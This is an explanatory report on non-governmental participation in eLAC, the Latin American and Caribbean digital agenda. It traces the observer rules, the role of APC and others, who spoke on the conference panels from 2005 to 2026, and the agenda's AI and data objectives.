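# Civil society and other non-governmental participation in eLAC, the digital agenda for Latin America and the Caribbean

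## What is eLAC, and what standing does it give to non-governmental actors?

eLAC is the digital policy agenda that the governments of Latin America and the Caribbean agree among themselves and renew at ministerial conferences, of late every two years. The name covers both the document and the process that produces it, and the year in it is the year the agenda runs to. Each agenda is a list of objectives on matters such as broadband coverage, digital skills, data protection, online public services and, increasingly, artificial intelligence. The Economic Commission for Latin America and the Caribbean (ECLAC, or CEPAL in Spanish) serves as technical secretariat. ECLAC is one of the regional commissions of the United Nations. It dates from 1948, has its headquarters in Santiago, Chile, and counts 46 member states, 13 of them from outside the region.

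Governments adopt the agenda. Companies, internet bodies, research networks and rights groups also take part, and their formal standing comes from a few short passages in the agenda's rules.

### From the World Summit to a regional agenda

*Digital agenda for Latin America and the Caribbean*, a web page by ECLAC, the eLAC secretariat, dates the region's cooperation to July 2000, when governments convened by Brazil and ECLAC approved a declaration in Florianópolis on technology for development. The larger push came from the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), a UN summit that met in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005. Each region held preparatory meetings. The Latin American and Caribbean governments used theirs to raise internet governance and open-source software, and in Rio de Janeiro in June 2005 they adopted the Rio Commitment and a plan of action, eLAC2007. The ministerial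 conference grew out of these preparations, as ECLAC (2024) told the UN commission that reviews the summit's results.

Nine more conferences have followed. At the latest, in São Paulo, 24 countries approved eLAC2028 and Brazil took over the presidency, according to *América Latina pacta su hoja de ruta hacia la soberanía digital* (Rodríguez, 2026).

| Conference | What governments adopted |
|---|---|
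| Rio de Janeiro, June 2005 | eLAC2007 plan of action |
| San Salvador, February 2008 | eLAC2010 plan of action |
| Lima, November 2010 | eLAC2015 plan of action |
| Montevideo, 2013 | Work plan for 2013–2015 |
| Mexico City, 2015 | eLAC2018 |
| Cartagena, April 2018 | eLAC2020 |
| Online, chaired by Ecuador, 2020 | eLAC2022 |
| Montevideo, November 2022 | eLAC2024 |
| Santiago, November 2024 | eLAC2026 |
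| São Paulo, December 2026 | eLAC2028 |

Much of an agenda takes shape before the ministers meet, so an organisation that first takes part at the conference has probably come late. A preparatory meeting in Montevideo agreed the draft of eLAC2015 on 23 and 24 September 2010. ECLAC made editorial changes and published the draft in October as *Propuesta de plan de acción sobre la sociedad de la información* (CEPAL, 2010), and the ministers considered it in Lima a month later. Drafts can still change after they circulate. The proposal for eLAC2026 had 35 objectives, according to the ECLAC slide presentation *Towards a New Regional Digital Agenda* (Alexander, 2023), and the adopted text has 38.

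For the second plan, eLAC2010, ECLAC opened the early stage to outsiders through a Delphi exercise, a survey in several rounds in which participants respond to the results of earlier ones. *Foresight tools for participative policy-making in inter-governmental processes in developing countries* (Hilbert, Miles and Othmer, 2009) reports five rounds and 1,454 contributions. The rules of eLAC2026 include no comparable public step. In the declaration they adopted alongside eLAC2026, ministers thanked the private sector, civil society, the technical community and development banks for their part in drafting the plan, but did not indicate how any of them had contributed.

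The agenda does not appear to be legally binding on governments. This is an inference from the form of the documents, since neither the agenda's text nor ECLAC's descriptions of it define its legal status. *Analysis of participation and incidence in the eLAC process* (2008), a study by APC and ITeM, two non-governmental organisations that took part, comes closest to describing that status directly. It calls the contents of the 2005 plan "political commitments and goals". ECLAC's briefing note *eLAC* (2026) similarly refers to "government-agreed regional agendas" that set common priorities.

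The full text of eLAC2026, in ECLAC's *Report of the Ninth Ministerial Conference on the Information Society* (2025), also suggests that the agenda is not binding. It has no clause on ratification, sanctions or the settlement of disputes. Its ten numerical targets are for the region as a whole, so no single government can be in breach of them. An Ecuadorian database applies the label "politically-binding" to ECLAC's *Report of the Thirty-Ninth Session of the Economic Commission for Latin America* (2022), not to eLAC, although a resolution of that session was the basis for convening the 2024 conference. A rights group can therefore use an unmet objective to embarrass a government, but not as grounds for a lawsuit.

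### Sectors, organisations and the word "multistakeholder"

People who work on internet policy usually sort participants into five sectors: governments, business, civil society, academia and the "technical community", meaning the bodies that run or support internet infrastructure. A multistakeholder process involves all five, but the term doesn't specify how much power each one holds, and people who use it disagree a good deal about this.

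In its 2024 submission, ECLAC described multistakeholder engagement as "input" from governments, civil society, the private sector and technical experts. Before the San Salvador conference of 2008, civil society organisations had asked for a seat in eLAC's coordinating body with the same authority as governments, but they received the role of observer. The agendas have stayed closer to input than to equal authority. Objective 9 of eLAC2026, on regulation, provides for stakeholders to participate "in accordance with their roles and responsibilities". That wording comes from WSIS, whose outcome documents reserve authority over internet-related public policy for states.

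Seven organisations recur in accounts of who takes part in eLAC, or might. The Association for Progressive Communications (APC) is an international network of civil society groups that work on internet access and rights. Organisations in the region chose it as their link to eLAC in 2008, and APC reported that they chose it again for eLAC2015. Derechos Digitales is a digital rights organisation that began in Chile and works across Latin America.

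On the business side, ALAI, the Latin American Internet Association, represents internet companies, and ASIET represents telecommunications operators. The Latin American and Caribbean Internet Governance Forum (LACIGF) is an annual multistakeholder meeting that takes no binding decisions. LACIGF (2016) listed ALAI and ASIET as private sector members of its programme committee, and APC and Derechos Digitales as civil society members, although ALAI's name could be mistaken for that of a technical or users' body.

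LACNIC, a non-profit in Montevideo, is one of the world's five regional internet registries and allocates internet addresses in the region. *La gobernanza de los recursos de Internet en América Latina* (Fernández Ruiz, 2025), the notes of a LACIGF session, placed LACNIC in the technical community. The Internet Society is an international non-profit that promotes an open internet, partly through local chapters. RedCLARA links the research and education networks of Latin American countries, which puts it somewhere between the technical community and academia.

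### The follow-up mechanism, level by level

Section C of eLAC2026 sets out who runs the agenda between its adoption and its replacement. There are four levels, and ECLAC is the secretariat for all of them. It is not yet clear whether eLAC2028 keeps the same arrangements.

The **Ministerial Conference** is the highest decision-making body. It evaluates progress towards the objectives and can change the mechanism itself, including the rules on observers. Membership is limited to countries of the region, so Spain and the United States, although members of ECLAC, attended in 2024 as observers. Non-governmental bodies can take part as speakers, and ALAI, ASIET, RedCLARA and APC all had panellists in Santiago. However, the panels were separate from the adoption of the agenda, which ECLAC recorded as an act of the participating countries alone. Section C does not specify who may attend or speak.

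Between conferences, the **Presiding Officers**, also called the Board, are in charge. They supervise activities, approve the formation of working groups, draw up the programme of work and represent the agenda in other international forums. Section C provides for two representatives from each of four subregions, eight in all, but the Santiago conference elected seven countries, with Chile as chair, so governments evidently apply their own rules with some flexibility. Section C expressly provides for organisations outside government only at the level of the Board, through the observer rule discussed below.

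Each government appoints or endorses an institution or person as the country's contact, or **national focal point**. The focal point organises the country's participation, arranges for its representation at preparatory meetings and identifies coordinators for working groups. An organisation outside government can ask its own country's focal point for a hearing, a place in the delegation or nomination as a coordinator, but no rule obliges the focal point to consult anyone. Section C refers to "institutions and individuals" as possible coordinators and does not confine the role to public bodies, although ECLAC's web page refers to a "coordinating country".

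**Working groups** carry out specific tasks under a coordinator. They exchange experience, build skills, produce analysis and develop regional projects, and presumably do much of the agenda's substantive work between conferences. Under the membership rule, participants "will be designated by the countries".

That wording does not exclude non-governmental experts, so a ministry could designate someone from a university or a rights group. But the expert would depend on a government for the seat, and governments have least reason to nominate the groups most likely to criticise their digital policy. A regional organisation that works across twenty countries has no obvious country to designate it. Section C does not provide for the observers admitted by the Presiding Officers to sit in working groups.

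ECLAC, the **technical secretariat**, has no vote, but it supports the Presiding Officers, helps to organise the working groups, produces studies and indicators, and helps to prepare both the preparatory meeting and the conference. Its influence over outside participation is therefore likely to be considerable, though informal. It also contributes an observatory that collects data on digital development and a Policy Lab for designing digital policies. Section C describes the lab as a place for public agencies, the private sector, academia and the technical community to share knowledge, but does not mention civil society. This may just be loose drafting, as ECLAC's account of the lab's presentation in Santiago adds "other stakeholders".

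### What "may allow" amounts to

Under the observer rule, which is also a single sentence, the Presiding Officers "may allow" international organisations and organisations from the private sector, the technical community and civil society to participate as observers. The list does not include academia, so a university would have to apply under another heading.

Section C uses the word "may", which leaves admission to the Presiding Officers' discretion. It contains no admission criteria, no procedure or deadline for applying, and no duty to give reasons for a refusal. It does not set a number of places for any sector, so the Presiding Officers could admit five business associations and no rights group and still comply with the text. It also does not specify what observers can do once admitted, such as whether they can receive documents, speak at meetings or propose items for discussion.

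Governments have used firmer language in the past. The San Salvador Commitment of 2008, as APC and ITeM reproduce it, said the follow-up mechanism "will also request" the participation of two observers, one from civil society and one from the private sector. Civil society organisations were to choose theirs by consensus. Under eLAC2015, civil society, the technical community and private sector associations had one place each. The present rule is broader because it sets no limit on numbers and also names international organisations. But it no longer assures the sectors a place or gives them a stated right to choose who fills it, which makes it weaker on the point that matters more for independence.

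ECLAC describes the role of observers more fully on its web page. It says that an "Observers' Community" takes part in the Board, provides technical support, and helps to design, implement and monitor the programme of activities. Observers also join ad hoc commissions "as deemed appropriate", but the page does not specify who decides this. From this page alone, a reader would conclude that observers are working partners with settled functions.

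The two descriptions do not strictly contradict each other, since a body that the Presiding Officers have admitted may well do everything on ECLAC's list. But the web page is the secretariat's description, while section C is what the governments adopted, and section C does not entitle observers to the functions on the page. If the Presiding Officers stopped inviting observers to help with monitoring, they would not breach any provision of section C. This fits a little awkwardly with objective 7 of the same agenda, in which governments undertake to strengthen coordination with business, academia, the technical community and civil society in order to "design, implement and monitor" digital policies. That is nearly the role that the web page gives to observers and that section C leaves to the Presiding Officers' discretion.

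It is hard to judge how the discretion works in practice, because there appears to be no public list of current observers. ECLAC names none on its web page. In its list of participants for the 2024 conference, it uses "observer" only for states and lists the people from ALAI, ASIET, RedCLARA and APC as panellists. Speaking on a panel does not show that the speaker's organisation has observer status with the Presiding Officers.

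The roles of LACNIC and the Internet Society are even less clear. The rule could cover both, but no public document seems to set out a role for either in the current mechanism. Neither is in the 2024 list of participants, but this is weak evidence that they were absent, since the list relies on what participants entered in a register and has far fewer names than the 350 people ECLAC counted at the conference. In a 2008 survey by APC and ITeM, respondents named 162 actors with some relevance to the region's technology policy, and LACNIC ranked fifth. However, the survey measured perceived importance in regional policy at large, not whether an organisation had a role in eLAC.

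## What did civil society gain between 2005 and 2022?

Civil society had no formal place in eLAC in 2005. By 2022 it was an observer, could comment on drafts and did a small share of the work between conferences, and the agendas included some wording favourable to it. It had no vote and rarely had a prominent speaker at the conferences. Much of the evidence comes from APC, which was civil society's observer for much of the period and so had some reason to present the role as worthwhile.

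### How the observer role came about

Valeria Betancourt, APC's policy coordinator for the region, complained that participation had "always been the Achilles' heel of eLAC2007", the first plan. Organisations outside government lacked information about the process and had no channel for consultation. According to APC (2007), in 2006 it drew up a proposal to address both problems and sent it to ECLAC and the four governments then overseeing the plan: Brazil, Ecuador, El Salvador, and Trinidad and Tobago. The proposal became a formal input to their coordination meeting in Santiago that November. ECLAC later started a newsletter on meetings and progress, and ran a foresight study with interviews and a public survey. APC reported that these steps followed its proposal but did not say that the proposal caused them.

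Civil society next asked, before the San Salvador conference of February 2008, for a seat with the same authority as governments. The organisation that held it would mainly have brought others into debates, decisions and implementation. Some governments would not support this, and the compromise was an observer, although APC and ITeM noted that nobody had defined the observer's role. ECLAC's *San Salvador Commitment* (2008), the official English text, is slightly firmer on admission than the wording they reproduced. It provides that the follow-up mechanism "shall invite" the two observers, but it does not assign them any functions either.

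The organisations that had followed the World Summit through a shared mailing list then held an online discussion and chose APC. APC's regional staff had missed the San Salvador meeting because it clashed with another, and ITeM had stood in for them.

In the plan itself, eLAC2010, Measure 60 also provided for civil society to participate, along with business and academia, in designing national technology programmes. Measure 67 called for indicators of how far national policymaking had involved several sectors. In an annex, governments gave examples of organisations active on particular measures. They listed APC beside eleven of these measures, more in recognition of its expertise than as an assignment of work.

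A few months later, APC and ITeM invited 286 people active in the region's technology policy to take a survey, and 85 answered at least some of the questions. Of the 53 who rated civil society's influence on eLAC, 32 called it average, seven high, and 14 low or nil. Nobody chose "very high". Government respondents gave higher ratings than civil society respondents, and APC and ITeM suspected this was partly because civil society organisations were running the survey. Forty-seven of the 53 wanted civil society to have a larger part in eLAC's coordination and working groups.

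Some interviewees criticised civil society. One thought that organisations had wasted their opportunities by declaring principles instead of pursuing specific changes to the text. Another complained that some groups attended erratically and prepared little, which made governments distrust the rest. Money was also a problem, since monitoring dozens of commitments for two or three years costs much more than attending a conference. APC had just taken on its role in eLAC, and 20 of the 53 respondents knew little or nothing about its participation.

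When the organisations renewed APC's role for eLAC2015, APC appointed Dafne Sabanes Plou of its women's networking programme as its representative.

### Montevideo 2013 and Mexico City 2015

Representatives of 15 countries signed the *Montevideo Declaration* (2013) at the Fourth Ministerial Conference in Montevideo, which Betancourt attended for APC. Before the conference, APC and its partners in a project on 25 years of the information society in the region held a side event called "Open Development", on the policies needed for technology to contribute to open societies and more dynamic economies. There APC could choose the subject and the speakers, which an observer cannot do at the conference itself. APC did not claim that anything from the event reached the declaration.

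APC's report of the conference also names the observers of the time, which ECLAC's web page does not do today. There were four: APC, the address registry LACNIC, and two business associations, ALETI for information technology firms and AHCIET for telecommunications companies. Civil society therefore had one observer and business had two, although the eLAC2015 arrangements had provided for one each. Thirteen non-governmental organisations also attended, among more than 500 participants. The plan of action that governments adopted included activities on internet governance and on human rights in the digital environment, both long-standing concerns of APC.

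Civil society attendance appears much higher at the Mexico City conference of August 2015. SELA's *Countries in the Region Agree to Continue Strengthening Regional Cooperation* (2015), a news item from an intergovernmental economic body, reported 12 observing civil society organisations and 22 non-governmental organisations among more than 400 people. SELA did not name the 12 or explain how they differed from the 22, and the "observer agencies" of 2013 had included business associations, so the apparent tripling of observers in two years may reflect a difference in what was counted. The attendance figures also do not show who spoke or whether anyone in government listened.

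The declaration that 18 countries signed in Mexico City was more promising. It committed them to internet governance through democratic processes with "significant and responsible participation by all actors", among them civil society, academia, the technical community and users. ECLAC's executive secretary, Alicia Bárcena, used a more traditional formula in her closing speech, calling for international management of the internet to be "multilateral, transparent and democratic", with the full participation of the other sectors. "Multilateral" ordinarily means between governments, so the two formulas differ on who would be in charge.

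### Cartagena, April 2018

The Sixth Ministerial Conference, where delegates from 23 countries endorsed eLAC2020, best shows how useful the observer role was, because members of the same delegation described both the role's failings and its results. Pablo Viollier, a policy analyst at Derechos Digitales, and Julián Casasbuenas, director of the Colombian organisation Colnodo and an APC board member, attended for APC.

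In a piece published by APC (2018), Viollier concluded that the conference had "produced mixed results". There was little space for multistakeholder participation, and no civil society representative was a main speaker in the plenary sessions. But he welcomed the declaration's emphasis on privacy and its acknowledgement that all sectors should take part. He hoped this would lead to more meaningful participation and to future conferences more focused on people's rights. His complaint about participation deserves some weight, since APC had little to gain from publicising how small a part its own sector had played.

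Casasbuenas was more positive. He listed recommendations that APC had made as an observer and that he said governments had taken into account. ECLAC's *Programme of Regional Cooperation Activities of the Digital Agenda for Latin America* (2018) reproduces the 30 objectives of eLAC2020, so his list can be checked against the adopted text.

| Theme on Casasbuenas's list | Where it appears in eLAC2020 |
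|---|---|
| Efficient use of spectrum to reach remote areas | Objective 1, on broadband plans |
| Reusable components and open source | Objective 11, which refers to "open solutions" |
| Open government | Objective 13 |
| Digital services and local content, including in indigenous languages | Objective 18 |
| Digital culture, skills and responsible use | Objective 19 |
| A comprehensive approach to gender equality | Objective 23 |
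| Open standards and technological neutrality | Objective 27 |
| Privacy, consumer protection, public information and free expression | Objective 28 |

Every theme is there, often in nearly the same words. The only noticeable difference is that "open solutions" is vaguer than "open source", though one activity planned under objective 11 was to adapt two open source programs.

The comparison confirms that Casasbuenas described the agenda accurately. It can't confirm that APC was the reason for any of it, because anyone could have drawn up much the same list from the final text, whether or not APC had made any recommendations. Some of the themes were also ten years old by 2018. In San Salvador, governments had already set up a working group on gender, renewed one on software and promised citizens access to public information. APC was lobbying in those years too, so it may have influenced these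 themes earlier, but their age suggests that governments needed less persuading in 2018.

Better evidence would be a draft that changed after APC commented on it, or a demand that a government first resisted and then accepted. Casasbuenas mentioned neither, and he did not list any recommendations that governments rejected. His list fits equally well with APC having influenced eight of the 30 objectives and with APC having recommended what governments already intended to do.

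Critics outside the delegation focused on what was missing. In *Texto Oficial de la Declaración de Cartagena eLAC 2020*, a message to a mailing list of internet users' organisations, Pisanty (2018) argued that the internet community carried too little weight in ECLAC's decisions. His first example was the absence of net neutrality, the principle that operators should treat all internet traffic alike. None of the 30 objectives mentions it. The "technological neutrality" in objective 27 is a different idea, that regulation should not favour one technology over another. His second example was that limits on the use of personal data applied to companies without matching limits on states. Objective 28 supports this less clearly, since it opposes "improper and unauthorized use of data" without specifying by whom, though a rights group might still have wanted it to name the state.

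In the declaration, the governments credited the observers with "significant contributions to the process" since 2008. Sabanes Plou thought that APC had been able to raise civil society's concerns, especially about internet governance and digital inclusion, and that substantial objectives on both had followed.

Viollier's criticism and Casasbuenas's list are compatible. Because drafting starts so early, a recommendation to the drafters could change the text more than a speech in the plenary, so an observer could plausibly have had some effect on it while remaining almost invisible at the conference.

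The programme of activities for 2018–2020, which the Presiding Officers and working group coordinators prepared that July, gave APC one task. Under the working group on infrastructure, coordinated by Paraguay, APC and the Internet Society were to support research into local and community access networks. The telecommunications association ASIET had three tasks, and the Internet Society had four, including the one it shared with APC. For the activities on gender, cybercrime and internet governance, the programme lists supporting organisations as "Not applicable". On privacy, it plans regional guides, a workshop on legal frameworks and a forum on regulation that also covers free expression, but it names no civil society organisation to support them. The planners thus wanted APC's help with connectivity, but not with the subjects on which a rights organisation was most likely to disagree with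 a government.

### Online in 2020, and Montevideo again in 2022

Observers gained a chance to give their views while the eLAC2022 agenda was being drafted, ahead of the seventh conference, which the pandemic moved online, from 23 to 26 November 2020. CEPAL's *Propuesta Agenda Digital para América Latina y el Caribe eLAC2022* (2019), an early version of the proposed agenda, drew on a survey of national focal points and observers. For the later version, CEPAL also consulted the working groups. The survey reached fewer people than the open Delphi exercise for eLAC2010, but it gave the secretariat the observers' views alongside those of the governments' own contacts before the political negotiation began.

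ECLAC's *Report of the Eighth Ministerial Conference on the Information Society* (2023) is a full official record of the eighth conference, held in Montevideo from 16 to 18 November 2022. It names the speakers on 13 panels and lists the participants. Its summary of attendance mentions governments, international bodies, cooperation agencies and the private sector, but not civil society. This was probably an oversight, because ECLAC's news item from the conference, *Participants Analyze Digitalization's Impacts on Social Inclusion, Education and Labor Policies* (2022), included civil society and the technical community.

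Few civil society representatives attended. Article 19, a freedom of expression organisation, sent an officer from its digital rights programme in Mexico and Central America. Three other groups sent one person each: OBSERVACOM, which studies media regulation; ILDA, which promotes open data; and a Colombian association of internet users. Huawei sent four people. ECLAC's list of participants has headings for academia and the private sector but none for civil society, so these groups appear under "Other participants", alongside a cyberdefence official, a law firm and the Costa Rican coffee institute.

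None of these four groups had a speaker. The panels had 70 places, not counting moderators. By a rough count, companies and business associations, including Google, Amazon Web Services, Telefónica and Mercado Libre, filled eleven. The technical community filled about six, with speakers from LACNIC, the Internet Society, RedCLARA and ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system. The closest to civil society were three policy institutes: the Datasphere Initiative, Centro México Digital and the Institute of Digital Development. No organisation devoted mainly to digital rights spoke. All five panellists on the digital government and citizen participation panel were government officials.

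Neither APC nor Derechos Digitales had a panellist, and neither is listed among the academic, business or other participants, though somebody from either group may have attended without registering. This is still a marked change from Cartagena, where APC had a delegation and publicly took credit for parts of the text.

The agenda adopted in Montevideo, eLAC2024, reflected discussions at a preparatory meeting in Quito on 21 September, eight weeks earlier. None of its 31 goals mentions civil society. Goal 8 provides for round tables with "the private sector and key stakeholders", and goal 9 for collaboration with all stakeholders, which is less specific than measure 60 was in 2008. But in the accompanying declaration, ministers recognised civil society's part in drawing up the agenda and invited it to help carry out the agreements.

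Goal 1 may contain a more concrete gain. It recommends community networks, which residents build and run themselves, as a complement to other ways of providing broadband. The equivalent objective of eLAC2020 had not mentioned these networks, which APC and the Internet Society were supposed to research under the 2018 programme. The sequence suggests that APC's work between conferences had some effect, though it does not show who proposed the reference to these networks.

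## Who was heard at the conferences of 2024 and 2026?

Preparation of eLAC2026 began in earnest at a meeting in Montevideo from 12 to 14 March 2024, eight months before ministers adopted the agenda. Delegates from 14 countries attended, compared with 22 at the conference itself. The fullest account of the meeting is an ECLAC news item, *Delegates from 14 Countries in the Region and Other Actors Met* (2024). It also mentions international organisations, "public and private institutions" from the region, and countries belonging to the EU-LAC Digital Alliance, a cooperation programme between the European Union and Latin America and the Caribbean. It does not name civil society or the technical community. Some of their members may have been among the "specialists" it mentions, or have counted as private institutions, but the item does not confirm this.

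The speakers ECLAC did name were all officials. Those from Uruguay's digital government agency, Chile's telecommunications ministry and ECLAC gave the welcome. At a special session of the Digital Alliance, a Czech minister discussed artificial intelligence in industry and trade, and an EU adviser presented the European law on AI. Experts from the region also spoke at that session, but ECLAC did not identify them. European officials spoke about AI while the agenda was still open, but it is unclear whether any rights group from the region did.

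It is also unclear who could comment on the draft. ECLAC said the meeting was meant to "debate and chart a course" for the new agenda, but did not say whether a text was in circulation, who could respond to it or by when. There seems to be no account of a survey like the one for eLAC2022, and no published comments. Without the comments, outsiders cannot compare what organisations asked for with what governments accepted.

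### The panels in Santiago

The record is much better for the conference of 7 and 8 November 2024. ECLAC's official report names everyone who sat on the five panels. One of the 37 panellists, not counting moderators, came from a civil society organisation, Valeria Betancourt of APC.

| Panel | Public bodies of the region | Foreign and international public bodies | Business | Research and technical bodies | Civil society | Total |
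|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Governance and institutions | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| 2. Productivity | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| 3. Inequality and inclusion | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| 4. Digital government, data and security | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 5. Cooperation and partnerships | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| **Total** | **16** | **11** | **6** | **3** | **1** | **37** |

The first column includes ministers, civil servants, regulators and a Uruguayan member of parliament. The second covers UN bodies, the US State Department, a regional development bank and similar institutions. Five of the 11 panellists in the second column worked for European institutions or European cooperation programmes. The six business speakers came from Google, Amazon Web Services, Telefónica Chile, the consultancy SmC+, and the associations ALAI and ASIET.

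Three panellists are hard to classify because their organisations are neither ordinary companies nor advocacy groups. They came from RedCLARA, the Spanish applied research centre Tecnalia, and Cetic.br, a Brazilian centre that studies how people use the internet. They are listed in a separate column, though Tecnalia could be moved to the business column because it sent its business development director. Counting all three as civil society, on the grounds that they are not commercial companies, would give four civil society speakers out of 37.

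A stricter count would give none, since Betancourt represented LACIGF's multistakeholder committee, not APC or civil society as such. The list of participants also includes a second Telefónica Chile employee among the panellists, but the account of the panel does not mention that person, and the table follows the account.

Business had almost exactly the same share of the places as in Montevideo in 2022, about 16 per cent. The internet bodies did worse than in 2022, as LACNIC, the Internet Society and ICANN had no speakers this time. Digital rights groups did slightly better, and their one speaker was also a small improvement on Cartagena, where civil society had no main speaker in the plenary.

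However, that speaker's panel was not the most useful one for a rights organisation. The first panel, on governance and AI, discussed public participation and rules that uphold human rights, and all seven panellists were officials or legislators. The fourth discussed privacy and the handling of personal data, and included Amazon Web Services but no rights group. Betancourt, the only civil society speaker, was on the fifth, about cooperation and partnerships, with eight people from international organisations, foreign governments and development agencies. None of them represented the Latin American and Caribbean governments that were about to adopt the agenda, although delegates from those governments may have been listening from the floor.

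ECLAC staff moderated four of the five panels, and a newspaper editor moderated the other. Nobody from business, civil society or the technical community gave a speech at the opening or closing session.

### Speaking time and influence

The table does not measure who shaped eLAC2026. ECLAC's *Programme* (2024) lists Betancourt's panel from 12:15 to 13:45 on the second day, followed immediately by a 15-minute slot for adopting the agenda and the Santiago Declaration. The nine panellists had at most ten minutes each, and governments had no realistic opportunity to rewrite an objective in response to them. The official report records no debate on the text. When RedCLARA announced beforehand that it would take part, it said the event would end with the approval of both documents.

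The speaker lists don't show who influenced the agenda, whether companies or APC. Google's place on the productivity panel is not evidence that it influenced the objectives on productivity, and the reference to civil society in objective 7 was very probably in the draft before Betancourt spoke. Civil society may also have had influence despite its single place, since any of these organisations could have written to ECLAC or lobbied a ministry in the months after the Montevideo meeting.

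Panel places show whom the organisers chose to put in front of ministers. A speaker can raise a subject that officials would have preferred to avoid, and may find it easier to approach them afterwards. But the record preserves little of what anyone argued, because ECLAC summarised each discussion collectively, without attributing points to speakers. It reported that participants in the fifth panel analysed the cooperation priorities of the LACIGF committee, but not what those priorities were.

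Governments could also have included organisations in their national delegations. The list of participants gives job titles for nearly 100 delegates from the region's governments, and all of them appear to have worked for public bodies. They included ambassadors, regulators, data protection officials and AI specialists from ministries, but apparently nobody from a rights group, a university or a company.

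### Was civil society there?

ECLAC's documents describe attendance differently. Its press release on the last day, *eLAC Begins a New Stage Centered on Concrete Actions and Projects* (2024), reported more than 350 representatives and named civil society and the technical community among the participants. The attendance section of the official report mentions UN agencies, intergovernmental organisations, cooperation agencies and the private sector, but neither civil society nor the technical community.

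The participant list does not settle the matter because it has no heading for non-governmental organisations, companies or academia. Its headings are for governments, the UN, intergovernmental organisations, development banks and cooperation agencies, panellists, and ECLAC's staff. ECLAC had also dropped the 2022 heading "Other participants", so someone from a rights group who went to Santiago but was not on a panel would have had no obvious place on the list.

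A rough count of the list gives about 170 different people, half the number in the press release. The release also puts the number of countries at 41, compared with 33 in the official report. The release's figures presumably include everyone who came, even people outside the official delegations, but ECLAC did not explain how it counted. The people missing from the list could include dozens of civil society representatives or hardly any.

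The two accounts are therefore compatible. The press release is almost certainly right that civil society took part, since Betancourt's presence alone would make that true, but it does not indicate how many took part. The official report's failure to mention civil society is only weak evidence that it was absent, because the 2022 report also left it out although several groups attended. Still, the official report is the one later readers will consult, and it makes civil society look even more marginal than it may have been.

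Unlike the press release, the Santiago Declaration deals with drafting as well as attendance. In its third resolution, ministers thanked civil society and other sectors for helping to draw up eLAC2026 and invited them to take an active part in carrying out the conference's agreements. They did not include academia among the sectors they thanked, although objective 7 of the agenda includes it.

The acknowledgement comes from governments, so it has more standing than a description by the secretariat, but it gives no details. It appears among courtesies to Uruguay, ECLAC, Chile and Brazil, and the 2022 declaration contained a similar one. Ministers may have been referring to substantial contributions, or they may have kept a customary paragraph. The account of the March meeting doesn't mention civil society, and no comments on the draft appear to be public, so the declaration is the main evidence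 that civil society had any part in preparing eLAC2026. It supports only the general conclusion that some organisations contributed something.

### São Paulo, December 2026

Much less is known about the tenth conference, which ECLAC and Brazil's Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation organised in São Paulo on 1 and 2 December 2026. *CEPAL reunirá a países de América Latina y el Caribe en Brasil* (Sociedad Noticias, 2026), published before the event, said that civil society organisations and specialists from the technical community were expected to attend, along with governments, international bodies and companies.

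The subjects were more promising for rights groups than those in Santiago, where none of the five panels had "rights" or "democracy" in its title. The programme that Sociedad Noticias described had eight working sessions, three of them close to what such groups do: inclusion, well-being and digital rights; AI and democracy; and the governance of AI. The others covered digital sovereignty; connectivity, computing and data; digital government; AI in production; and skills and work. The advance report did not name the speakers for any session, so it is unclear whether rights groups were among them. In 2022, even the panel on citizen participation had only government speakers.

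Coverage after the event is no more informative on this point. 24 Horas' *América Latina busca estrechar colaboración para dar impulso a la IA* (2026), a Deutsche Welle report carried by a Chilean broadcaster, quotes only Marco Llinás, who heads ECLAC's division for productive development. The Bolivian site eju.tv published the same text under the same headline, *América Latina busca estrechar colaboración para dar impulso a la IA* (2026), so the two articles are a single account. The journalist was mainly interested in the region's place in the AI economy, so the choice of one interviewee is not evidence that civil society was silent in São Paulo.

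An ECLAC photograph reproduced by eju.tv is captioned as showing "negotiation sessions" in São Paulo, which suggests that the text may have remained open to changes for longer than it did in Santiago. If governments were still negotiating there, participants who could speak to delegates could have influenced the wording, even without a place on a panel. It is unclear from the caption how much was still in dispute, or whether anyone from outside government was in the room.

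ECLAC also presented five documents at the conference, as 24 Horas reported. One reviewed progress under eLAC2026 and set out the basis for eLAC2028, so the secretariat supplied at least part of the analysis behind the new agenda. It is unclear from the coverage whether ECLAC consulted observers or rights groups for that document, or at what stage.

As of 5 December, three days after the close, several basic facts are still missing from that coverage:

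- which organisations, if any, ECLAC and governments consulted on the draft of eLAC2028;
- who spoke in the eight sessions, and how many people attended from each sector;
- whether the declaration again credits civil society with a part in the drafting, or provides for its participation in some firmer way;
- whether APC, Derechos Digitales or another rights group sent comments or issued a statement on the result.

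ECLAC has set up a website for the conference, as it did for Santiago, and the programme and declaration would normally appear there first. The official report is likely to take longer. ECLAC dated the Santiago report 2 April 2025, almost five months after the conference, and a similar interval would put the next one in late April 2027. If it follows the 2024 format, it will name the panellists but may again omit civil society representatives who attended without speaking.

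## What do the AI and data commitments say, and what do rights groups find missing?

Early coverage of eLAC2028 gives its themes but little of its wording, so eLAC2026 is still the best guide to what governments have agreed about AI and data. Eleven of its 38 objectives matter most here. They mention human rights, bias and privacy, but they rarely specify who has to act, and they offer no remedy to people treated unfairly by an AI system.

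### The AI objectives

Objective 10 is the main commitment on AI ethics in the text that ECLAC published with its conference report. Governments promise to establish "guidelines and regulations" that prioritise values including democracy, human rights, equity, privacy and transparency. The rules should also keep AI models secure, reduce bias and avoid reproducing inequalities.

Under the same objective, governments should also encourage innovation and keep regulation flexible, but there is no explanation of what to do when these aims conflict with the others. The word "prioritize" suggests that rights come first, although "development and well-being" are first on the list of priorities. The Santiago Declaration is less favourable to rights because it refers to "balancing the protection of individuals against incentives for technological progress", which implies that a government may trade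 some protection for more innovation. A ministry could quote the declaration to support light regulation or the objective to support strict regulation.

Governments justified flexibility by the speed of technical change. Companies often make the same case, arguing that detailed rules written for one generation of AI systems can obstruct the next without protecting anyone, and that small firms find such rules the hardest to comply with. This is a good argument against rules tied to a particular technique, but a much weaker one against duties that make sense whatever the technology, such as telling people that a system has assessed them or giving reasons for a refusal. Objective 10 does not distinguish between the two kinds of rule.

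The next five objectives are about using and developing AI. Objective 11 is to promote AI in health, education, environmental protection and important economic sectors, emphasizing local solutions. Objective 12 covers research and training, and objective 13 covers international collaboration, particularly on talent, data, infrastructure and national strategies. Under objective 14, governments encourage the use of emerging technologies in general, including quantum computing. Objective 15 is to support sharing software, AI models and data on the basis of open standards.

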